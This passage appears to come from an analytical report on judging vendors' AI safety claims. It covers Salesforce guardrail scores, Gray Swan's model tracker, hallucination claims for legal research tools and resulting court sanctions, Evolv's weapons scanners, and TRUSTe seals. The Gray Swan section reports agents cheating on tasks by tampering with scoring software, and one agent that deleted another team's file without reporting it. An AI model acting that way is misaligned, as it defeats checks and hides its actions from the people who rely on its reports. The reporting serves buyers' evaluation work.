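| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 71.3 | 71 |

Salesforce's models lead by 1.6 points on the public tests and by 7.5 on the private ones. The private tests contain about 10,000 examples based on the work of Salesforce's employees and some of its customers, including customer service and marketing. That makes them more relevant to a Salesforce buyer than general internet text. But Salesforce also trained its models on data from its employees' use of AI, so unlike the others, they had been trained on similar material. ShieldGemma drops from second place on the public tests to fourth on the private ones, which suggests that the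 rankings depend heavily on the choice of test. All the scores, including those of competitors, come from Salesforce.

The scores are F1 scores, which are not the percentage of attacks that a guardrail stops. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful messages that the guardrail flags, with precision, the share of flagged messages that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

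The same score can therefore describe very different products. Suppose two guardrails each screen 1,000 harmful messages mixed with harmless ones, and both score 93. One has 88% recall and 98.6% precision, so it misses 120 harmful messages and raises about a dozen false alarms. The other has 98.6% recall and 88% precision, so it misses only 14 but raises about 134 false alarms. A bank worried about data theft would probably prefer the second, while a shop that doesn't want to annoy its customers might prefer the first. Salesforce's post doesn't report recall and precision separately.

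F1 also depends on how common harmful messages are in the test. If a guardrail has 93% recall and 93% precision on a test where half the messages are harmful, it wrongly flags about 7% of the harmless ones. In real use, perhaps one message in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million messages, the same guardrail would catch 930 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 70,000 others. Only about one alert in 76 would be correct, and F1 would fall from 93 to below 3.

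The customer could reduce the false alarms by making the guardrail less sensitive, but the guardrail would then miss more attacks. The post doesn't give the share of harmful messages in Salesforce's tests, so a buyer can't do this calculation for SFR-Guard. Salesforce did include a public test of oversensitivity, with harmless questions such as how to "force kill" a computer program.

It's also unclear how the score of 93 relates to what a customer receives. The score belongs to a family of models with 50 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and only some of those models are in Salesforce's products. The score also averages results on many kinds of harmful content, so a model could spot hate speech very well and prompt injection less well. A reviewer should ask which model the score describes, whether that model is the one in the product, and how many attacks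 of the most worrying kind it missed. The same questions apply to guardrails from cloud companies, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Google's Model Armor.

Buyers can't judge how well a guardrail performs from its name. "Llama Guard", "ShieldGemma" and "WildGuard" all suggest protection in similar words, yet their scores on the private tests range from 71 to 85.5.

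### Public tests of the models themselves

Public testing by an outside organisation lets buyers compare many products on the same tasks, which neither a feature's brand name nor a vendor's own score can do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched on December 1, 2026, reports on 78 AI models and uses 17 sets of tests. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result.

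One set of tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and attempts each version of a task five times. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

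Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models could be due to chance, but this gap is far too large for that. It would be about five times its standard error even if every attempt at a scenario had the same result, which is the case where the test is most uncertain. By the same standard, the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6% of runs, could be due to chance.

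A buyer who trusted Google's name, or even the Gemini name, could not have anticipated a nearly eightfold difference. This matters for products like Agentforce because the Trust Layer works with models from several companies, and customers can choose among them or bring their own. If a customer switches models and keeps the layer, the product's safety will change even though its name stays the same. A reviewer should therefore ask which model an agent uses and look up that exact version.

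The tracker is not enough to tell whether a product is safe to buy. Its cheating test is run on models rather than complete products, and a model might do better or worse inside a vendor's guardrails. Cheating is also a different risk from leaking customer records. Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection are more relevant to a company that gives agents access to its data.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. The company sells AI security services, so it benefits when buyers worry about the models it tests. It also has its own products to promote, and a December 2 update to the tracker added injection results for a version of Nemotron that carries the name of Gray Swan's Cygnet. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, and reporting a large gap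 between two Google models would not obviously win it customers. Still, reviewers making an important purchase would be better off using the tracker to choose which models to test, and then testing them on their own company's tasks.

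## Legal research tools advertised as free of invented citations

Companies that sell legal research tools made claims that were more specific than a name like "Trust Layer" and easier for outsiders to test. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, told law firms that their new AI tools avoided "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make up. Lawyers had reason to care, since a court in New York punished lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the vendors' claims in *Hallucination-Free?* and concluded that they were overstated.

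### Why models invent cases and how retrieval helps

A language model writes by predicting likely next words from patterns in its training text, which may discuss a famous case thousands of times and an obscure one hardly at all. The model can still produce a citation for an unusual point that looks right whether or not the case exists, because citations follow a regular pattern of names, volume numbers and dates. According to earlier research cited by Magesh and colleagues, general-purpose models gave false answers to between 58% and 82% of legal questions.

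The specialist tools use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers a question, software searches a database of real cases and statutes for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. If a lawyer asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the tool can look up the date instead of relying on what the model retained from training.

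However, the search can return the wrong documents. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case called *Luther v. Locke*. The database also holds many decisions whose wording may match the question perfectly, even though higher courts have since overruled them or they apply only in another state.

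The model can also misread the right document. A tool in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court had held. In another answer, it attributed one party's statement to the judge. Court opinions include many arguments that the judge goes on to reject, so these mistakes are easy to make.

Retrieval therefore makes invented cases rarer, but it leaves many errors in which a real case doesn't support the claim it's cited for. These errors are harder to catch because a lawyer has to read the case to find them, while a search is enough to reveal an invented case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should focus on whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant court and at the relevant date.

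### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

LexisNexis's promise was narrower than it sounded. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company explained that "linked" means the user can click through to the cited document. If a citation has no link, the tool could not match it to the database. By that definition, even the answer about Judge Wilgarten was free of hallucinations, because its link led to a real case. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep the promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

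The links are still useful because they make citations quicker to check, but a lawyer may mistake a working link for a sign that the citation has already been checked.

Thomson Reuters says the home page of its Westlaw tool has warned since launch that the tool "can occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that lawyers should do additional research. Its advertising was less cautious, and the person who approves the purchase may have seen only the advertising.

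### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that had changed or differed between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

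The researchers entered the questions and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. A second person independently graded 48 of the answers and gave the same grade 85% of the time.

The table gives the results from spring 2024. The GPT-4 figures are those restated in *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of AI on Islamic law. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

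| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without a legal database | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three legal tools gave fewer false answers than GPT-4, but among complete answers, only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable. The two Thomson Reuters tools had lower error rates mainly because they gave fewer complete answers. This has some value because an incomplete answer does less harm than a false one, but the advertising described a different benefit.

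Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail.

Some errors came with signs of reliability. In a trial question before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered incorrectly, describing an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The answer cited a real case that had not been overturned, so the case correctly appeared with a positive symbol from LexisNexis's own service for checking whether decisions are still valid.

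Westlaw has a similar service, which puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. The researchers suspect that the AI tool suppressed citations to flagged cases but sometimes kept the claims based on them. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answer was removing the warning that would have led a lawyer to check.

### The dispute over access

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, which draws only on the company's guides and articles. Thomson Reuters objected that this product was not meant for researching cases and statutes. The objection was fair, but the company's refusals had contributed to the problem. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated nearly twice as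 often as Lexis+ AI, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024).

LexisNexis replied that its own data suggested a much lower error rate and that it had released a better version in late April, around the end of the test. But it also used the favourable part of the study, telling customers in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its product had significantly outperformed Ask Practical Law AI.

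Thomson Reuters said that its tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers used it, and that the study included types of question customers rarely asked. Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions were deliberately hard and that their results are not an estimate of the error rate in everyday use. But unusual questions can't explain the whole gap between the company's figure and the study's. Only 11% of the questions had a false premise, and the tools were most accurate on those. The tools also made frequent errors on general research questions.

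Even the company's own figure would not justify skipping checks. If each answer has a 90% chance of being accurate and errors are independent, a brief that relies on ten answers has a 65% chance of including at least one that is wrong. To bring that chance below 10%, the tool would have to be right about 99% of the time.

### Newer tests

The 2024 error rates are out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis's Protégé assistant and the current version of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel both came out in 2025.

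In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published *VLAIR*, a test of three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing where they came from. The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and scored six points higher than ChatGPT on citing valid and relevant sources. Overall, the four products scored between 74% and 78%, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

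A specialist tool thus had better sources than ChatGPT but didn't get more answers right, so it offers little advantage to a lawyer who doesn't read the sources.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were missing from the Vals report. Vals allows vendors to withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. The option to withdraw makes companies more willing to participate, but it also means that buyers mostly see results that the vendors find acceptable.

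*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the features that the two market leaders, Westlaw and LexisNexis, sell for comparing the law of all 50 states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states' unemployment insurance laws contained particular provisions. Westlaw's feature was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's reported 596 provisions that were not in the answer key, and LexisNexis's found only 29% of the provisions in the key.

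The true scores may be somewhat better. The answer key, from the US Department of Labor, omitted some real provisions, but the researchers corrected the scores only for STARA, a tool that some of them had helped develop. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters per question, so they had to shorten the background information. The test was a hard task in one area of law, and the typical error was to overlook or misread a statute rather than to invent a case.

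These results don't establish a current hallucination rate. The review *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that each study tested particular tools on a particular task. One study in the review found that law professors generally preferred AI answers to those of other professors. Another found that newer models did not always hallucinate less than older ones.

The advertising has changed too. Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* promotes CoCounsel Legal as "Fiduciary-Grade AI". A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, as a lawyer does for a client. Researchers could test whether a tool was "hallucination-free", but it is not clear what result would show that software was not fiduciary-grade.

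### Lawyers who did not check

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, two law firms filed a ten-page brief in April 2025. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cited cases did not exist, according to an order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling part of the case, told the firms that he could not verify two of the citations. They removed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner rejected the brief and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

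The errors came from an outline by Trent Copeland, a partner at the firm Ellis George, who had used CoCounsel, Google's Gemini chatbot and Westlaw's AI tool. Copeland said in a sworn statement that he did not know whether one of the tools had made the mistakes or he had copied something wrongly. He had used Gemini to look for cases about insurers accused of bad faith, and one of the non-existent cases was on that subject, so Gemini is a plausible source for it. The court did not establish which tool was at fault.

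Copeland knew that AI could be wrong. He had recently attended training on CoCounsel and had read the California State Bar's guidance, which told lawyers to check AI output. But he was busy preparing for a trial and assumed that someone had checked the citations before filing.

The lawyers at the other firm, K&L Gates, did not know that the outline involved AI. Ryan Keech, a partner there, said that after years of working with Copeland he "did not doubt the accuracy of any of those citations". He trusted them because of Copeland's reputation, not Westlaw's. K&L Gates had blocked its own lawyers from using CoCounsel until they completed training, but the block did not cover AI research from other firms.

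The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) provides clearer evidence about the tool. Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer in a drug case, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, which drafted his brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The brief contained three quotations that did not appear in the sources it cited, and it described one case as reversing a sentence increase that the court had actually upheld.

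Every authority in the brief was real, so checking that the cases existed would not have exposed the errors. The file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", first made the judges suspicious. Howe admitted that he had not properly verified the draft and said he was unfamiliar with the program. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It also cited the Stanford study and warned lawyers to learn a tool's weaknesses "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

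Neither Copeland nor Howe said that a specialist brand had made him less careful. This is only weak evidence that it hadn't, because both were explaining themselves to a court that was considering sanctions. Saying they had trusted the vendor would not have helped, since lawyers are responsible for their filings whatever tool they use, however well known its brand.

Lawyers have made the same mistake with general chatbots. The lawyer who did the research in *Mata* said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), the client found invented cases with Google's Bard chatbot, and his lawyer filed them because he thought another lawyer had supplied them. The failure at K&L Gates was similar. Haste, unfamiliarity with the tool and trust in a colleague are enough to explain these failures, even if a specialist brand had no effect.

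Afane and colleagues report that more than 400 court cases worldwide have involved citations or statutes fabricated by AI, largely from consumer chatbots. Specialist tools may be safer, or their users may check more, but chatbots probably also have many more users, including people who represent themselves in court. Errors from specialist tools are also less likely to come to light, because the other side is more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than one that the brief misdescribes.

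To isolate the brand's effect, researchers could give lawyers the same draft under either Westlaw's name or ChatGPT's and count the citations they open.

### How firms test the tools before buying

Some law firms do test legal AI. Reed Smith, Paul Weiss and several other large firms wrote questions for the Vals study. Thomson Reuters says many customers have chosen Westlaw after comparing it side by side with other products. It also says customers who tried the tool before its release were enthusiastic even when they found errors, because it saved them hours. If so, these buyers knew about the risk and accepted it, rather than being misled by the advertising. But this account comes from the seller, and firms that volunteer for a study probably test more than most.

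A small practice like Howe's could ask the tool 20 questions that the firm has already researched and read every source it cites. That is more realistic than writing 200 questions and hiring graders, which a small practice can't do. Even a larger firm couldn't easily automate the work with LexisNexis, whose terms of service prohibited automated access when Magesh and colleagues ran their test.

A trial of 20 legal research questions can expose a bad product. If a tool hallucinates on a third of such questions, as Westlaw's did in 2024, the chance that it answers all 20 without an error is about 1 in 3,000. But a tool with no errors in 20 answers could still have a true error rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A law firm could reasonably buy it, but its lawyers would still have to read the cases they cite.

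## Evolv's weapons scanners and the schools that bought them

A school can't see the knives its weapons scanner misses, so it depends more on the seller and outside testers than a lawyer who can look up a doubtful citation does. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells a scanner called Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It promoted Express with claims about AI, a university test report and a federal designation. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused Evolv of misleading customers about what the scanner could do. By then more than 800 schools in 40 states had it, according to the FTC.

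### How the scanner decides that something is a weapon

Express is a type of metal detector. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects as people walk through (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Software trained on past scans then estimates whether an object is more like a gun or a phone. If the object is similar enough to a weapon, a tablet shows where it is on the body, and a guard searches the person.

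The school chooses how sensitive the scanner is. A higher setting catches more weapons but also stops more students with laptops, though better software can improve both results. Evolv's advertising implied that AI had removed most of this trade-off. Visitors would not have to stop, take off their coats or empty their pockets, and customers would spend 70% less on labour than with metal detectors.

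According to Evolv's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the company designed Express to detect firearms, improvised explosives and "large tactical knives". Those priorities make sense for a stadium, but a school also has to worry about kitchen knives and pocketknives. Its staff could easily assume a "weapons detection" system finds those too.

### The outside test report

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner did fairly well. It withheld a 52-page version, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. The longer version showed that Express detected most guns but missed two very small handguns and caught only 58% of knives. The security research group IPVM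 published that version in autumn 2022, after receiving it by mistake through a public-records request.

Evolv had described the centre as "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the centre's conferences. If so, schools that sensibly asked for outside evidence received something closer to Evolv's own description of itself.

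A school could have found the problem with knives on its own in an afternoon, using a few knives and a police officer. If a scanner catches 58% of knives and each attempt is independent, there is a 99.6% chance that it will miss at least once in ten walk-throughs with a hidden knife.

### What the SAFETY Act designation covers

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 so that fear of lawsuits would not keep anti-terrorism products off the market. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the program. Evolv Express has held the program's standard approval, called Designation, since March 29, 2022, and the current term ends on March 31, 2027, according to DHS's *Approved Technologies*.

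The designation is some evidence that a product works. DHS's *Designations* explains that the seller has to show the product is effective through operational testing or earlier use. But the law sets no minimum detection rate, and the public entry for Express doesn't list how many guns or knives the scanner finds at any setting. Some of the criteria in the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) are unrelated to performance, such as whether the seller could face extraordinarily large claims and whether customers would probably have to go without the product if the law didn't protect it.

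The designation also isn't evidence that Express is better than an ordinary metal detector. DHS's register lists it as a "non-conventional Walk-Through Metal Detector" and doesn't mention AI. Four models from Garrett, which makes conventional detectors, have the same designation. One of them also has Certification, a higher level that requires "high confidence of enduring effectiveness", according to a DHS summary.

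Evolv's marketing overstated what its SAFETY Act designation from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) meant. Evolv's *Third-Party Testing* says the designation validates the scanner's "reliability at detecting concealed weapons", which is partly fair because DHS considers effectiveness. Peter George, then the chief executive, said it would "further validate our AI-based technology", in a statement that the reseller Lauttamus reposted as *Evolv Technology Awarded U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) SAFETY Act Designation*. A buyer could take that to mean DHS had confirmed that the AI worked better than older machines.

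The SAFETY Act's legal protection applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism, and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides which acts qualify. DHS sets how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and the seller's total liability can't exceed that amount. Courts can't award punitive damages. The *SAFETY Act for Liability Protection Fact Sheet* adds that victims may not bring similar claims against the buyer.

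Suppose DHS required the seller to carry $50 million of insurance, and terrorists then got guns past the scanners at a stadium and caused $200 million in losses. The seller would pay at most $50 million, and the stadium would owe nothing on those claims. If the product also had Certification, the seller could probably defeat the claims altogether, unless it had committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it submitted information to DHS.

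One student stabbing another would probably not qualify as terrorism, because the statute concerns methods meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. A school shooting might qualify if the Secretary decided that it did. The designation is unlikely to protect the school or Evolv in the kinds of violence that schools see most often.

### What schools checked and what they found

Some districts tested Express carefully. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* (Cera and Koppelman), the security director of the Madera district in California describes having law enforcement officers walk through the scanner with "every weapon imaginable". The director learned that some small knives could get through on the lighter settings and concluded that staff could adjust the scanner to suit each event. Staff in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, say they routinely test the machines' accuracy. Alexandria,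 Virginia, ran a pilot and then surveyed nearly 1,900 students, parents, staff and residents. Half agreed that it had made schools safer, and 27% disagreed.

These accounts probably overrepresent satisfied customers. An investment fund affiliated with Cera and Koppelman's publisher owned Evolv shares at the time, and districts that tested well have more reason to talk to reporters. NBC Chicago's investigation covers less satisfied districts but doesn't report what they had tested before they signed.

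Many buyers also seem to have relied on one another. According to its annual report, Evolv wins a well-known customer in a city and then asks for referrals to other organisations there, whose decision-makers often know each other. A neighbouring district's experience is useful evidence about false alarms, which everyone at the entrance notices, but much poorer evidence about missed weapons, because staff usually learn of a miss only if someone uses the weapon or a later search finds it. The Madera director, who was very pleased with Express, also said "we've just been lucky that nothing has happened".

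Buyers have published few figures on costs and alarms. The table draws on NBC Chicago, Cera and Koppelman, KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, and *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Powered Weapons Scanner Maker for Misleading Claims*. The last is an unsigned web article and the weakest of these sources.

| Buyer | Cost | Reported results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockford, Illinois | More than $2.5 million for five high schools | Five knives found; repeated alarms on items such as laptops | NBC Chicago |
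| Granite School District, Utah | $280,000 for a four-year lease, plus $250,000 a year for staff | Fewer weapons brought to school | KSL |
| Dorchester County, Maryland | Not reported | 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans; 123 weapons found | Cera and Koppelman |
| New York subway pilot, 2024 | Not reported | More than 100 false alerts in nearly 3,000 searches; no guns found | *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Powered Weapons Scanner Maker for Misleading Claims* |

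In Dorchester County, the scanners raised about 23 alerts per 100 scans, and one alert in 272 was for a weapon. So few alerts were for weapons mostly because few students carry them, just as most of a guardrail's alerts are false when attacks are rare. The high alert rate is harder to excuse, since Evolv had advertised fewer false alarms than metal detectors. Neither figure measures how many weapons the scanners missed.

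Frequent false alarms can also make guards less careful with the real ones. In Pittsburgh, Express flagged a student's gun in November 2024, but the school failed to confiscate it.

The subway pilot had a much lower rate of false alarms, perhaps because passengers carry fewer binders and laptops than students do. The Legal Aid Society still called the pilot "objectively a failure", according to StateScoop. The scanners found no guns, but this doesn't show that they missed any, because there may have been none to find.

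Several districts credit Express with deterring students from bringing weapons. In Prince William County, staff found 72% fewer non-firearm weapons in the scanners' first year than in the year before. If students had carried as many weapons as before, staff should have found more of them with the extra screening, so the drop is some evidence of deterrence. It could also mean that staff searched less in other ways once the scanners arrived, which would be a physical version of displaced scrutiny.

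In the best-known failure, in October 2022, someone brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner at a New York school and stabbed a student. This was almost certainly the stabbing after which the Utica district cancelled its contract. Before cancelling, the school raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to Gizmodo. The earlier rate was therefore about 25%, close to Dorchester County's. In Columbus, Ohio, someone was stabbed at a high school two months after the district signed a $3 million contract.

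### Whether the designation served as cover

The cover account predicts that a buyer who doubts that a scanner works well may still want one with legal protection. Sellers and lawyers promote the designation this way. In an announcement in Defense and Munitions, ZeroEyes, which sells software that looks for guns in camera footage, says designation "eliminates the third-party liability" of its customers for terrorism claims. The National Law Review advises companies that the designation helps their reputation even without an attack, because it shows that a federal agency has examined the technology. Evolv tells investors that it believes the designation sets it apart from its peers.

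The motive is plausible for stadiums, which draw large crowds and could be sued after a terrorist attack. The Houston Astros got DHS approval for their ballpark's entire security programme.

The legal protection explains much less about schools' choices. It is unlikely to apply to an ordinary stabbing, and a school that wanted it could have bought one of Garrett's designated metal detectors. The protection might lead a buyer to reject a rival scanner that lacks the designation, but not to choose Express over a conventional detector that has it.

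The mark might still protect a superintendent's reputation, because the superintendent could tell angry parents that a federal department had reviewed the scanner, and few parents would ask about the definition of terrorism. But the school officials whom Cera and Koppelman quote talk about weapons found, deterrence and the speed of the queue, and none mentions the designation. A request for proposals that required SAFETY Act status without asking for detection rates would be better evidence that the mark influenced buyers.

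### The FTC's case and the right to cancel

The FTC alleged that Evolv made false or unsupported claims that Express detected all weapons, ignored harmless items and outperformed metal detectors on accuracy, speed and labour costs. It made a separate allegation about the supposedly independent test report. According to the FTC, Evolv responded to complaints about knives in 2023 by offering a more sensitive setting, but warned that some knives would still get through, false alarms would rise and schools might need more staff. The company also suggested conveyor belts for diverting harmless items, which made screening more like using the cheaper metal detectors that Express was supposed to improve on.

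Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. Evolv (2024) said the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products and had looked only at past marketing. But by Ferguson's account, the complaint did challenge efficacy, because it alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. The settlement doesn't declare Express useless or take it off the market. Evolv also said it had always encouraged customers to run their own tests and talk to other users. This was good advice, but Evolv had made it harder to follow by withholding the longer report.

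A federal magistrate judge signed the order on December 5, 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out which schools could cancel their contracts. Schools must have signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and the order excluded those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them at a school. Most of these exclusions apply to customers who had ample opportunity to see how the scanners performed before committing to them or buying more. The remedy therefore went to schools that were more likely to have relied on Evolv's claims.

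Schools that cancelled would owe nothing for later years but would get no refund for earlier ones. A 2021 Supreme Court decision stopped the FTC from using the law it relied on here to recover money for past violations. All five commissioners voted for the case, but Holyoak opposed the right to cancel (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Ferguson thought that right was lawful but "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

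Five of the 65 customers who could cancel did so, according to Evolv (2025). Those five had 24 of the 237 scanners involved, and all asked to keep theirs until the end of the school year. Four of the customers who stayed bought more.

This suggests that most customers valued Express, but not that the original claims were accurate. By then these schools had used it for well over a year, so their opinions may have depended more on experience than on advertising. Cancelling also meant finding another system or explaining to parents why there was none. One email from Dorchester County's records read, "Doing nothing was NOT an option." A sheriff's office in Tennessee instead promised to evaluate other technologies before spending more on Evolv's.

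The company has kept growing, reporting revenue of $38.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, up 32% on a year earlier (Evolv, 2026). It now words its claims more carefully. Its latest annual report says its products help distinguish "many real weapon threats" from "many harmless personal items". In June 2026 DHS also designated the company's bag scanner, eXpedite, and Evolv (2026) told customers only that the status "may provide certain liability protections".

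### When a safety claim is deceptive

US law prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a seller's claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the customer's decision. The agency doesn't have to prove that the seller intended to deceive anyone or that a particular school skipped a check. Evolv's claim about labour costs was clearly material, because over four years Granite would spend $1 million on staff to run the scanners and only $280,000 on the lease.

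A seller also needs to have evidence for a factual claim by the time it makes the claim. The Evolv order requires objective tests or research by qualified people, using methods that the relevant profession accepts. It also covers claims made "through the use of a product name", so a name can be deceptive even if the small print is accurate. California's regulator made that argument about Tesla's "Autopilot".

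In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The subpoenas, which demand information but do not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026).

If the FTC applies the same test, it will compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with the evidence they had at the time. The result would depend on whether a vendor had exaggerated, however good its guardrail was. Since a mediocre guardrail could pass if its vendor had been frank about its limits, buyers shouldn't take the absence of an FTC case as evidence that a product is safe.

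## TRUSTe and other privacy seals on websites

Ten years before it settled with Evolv, the FTC received promises from TRUSTe, a company whose product was a privacy seal. TRUSTe began in 1997 as a Californian non-profit that certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. Its members included Microsoft and eBay. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such programmes as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. An outside researcher later compared sites that held the seal with sites that didn't, which directly shows whether the seal tracked real safety.

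### What a site did to get a seal

To get a TRUSTe seal, a website paid up to $7,999 a year and described its own practices to TRUSTe. According to Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), TRUSTe relied mainly on these self-assessments. A member had to disclose what personal data it collected and how it used that data, encrypt sensitive data such as card numbers, and let people unsubscribe from its emails. Federal law already required the unsubscribe function, and the card networks already required the encryption. The FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* describes a fuller process, in which TRUSTe also scanned sites, interviewed clients and reviewed pages by hand.

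TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer for download, so visitors who took the seal to mean a site was safe were assuming more than TRUSTe had checked.

Members also had to take part in Watchdog, TRUSTe's complaints process. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints in TRUSTe's published Watchdog reports from January 2003 onwards. TRUSTe reported that none of them led it to require a member to change its practices, undergo an on-site audit or give up its seal. Many complaints may have been groundless, but it is hard to believe that all were.

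### Why bad sites apply more often

A site will buy a seal if it expects to gain more than it spends on the fee and any changes the certifier requires. A strict certifier would force a site that makes its money from spam or spyware to give up much of its income. A lax certifier requires little more than a fee and a privacy policy, so such a site pays about the same as an honest one.

A bad site may also gain more from a seal than a famous shop, whose visitors already trust it. Visitors to an unknown site offering free gifts have reason to hesitate, and a seal may persuade some of them to hand over their details.

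Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year, and the gain from having one is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000 for honest sites and between $0 and $20,000 for bad ones. If the certifier accepts everyone, 20% of honest sites and 60% of bad ones will buy a seal. If 2.5% of all sites are bad, about 7.1% of sealed sites will be. If a stricter standard then costs each bad site another $10,000 in lost business, only 10% of bad sites will apply, and the share of bad sites among seal holders will fall to 1.3%.

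The general condition, which Edelman derives from Bayes' rule, is that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | honest site) > P(seal | bad site)

In words, honest sites must be more likely than bad ones to hold it. Adverse selection reverses the inequality.

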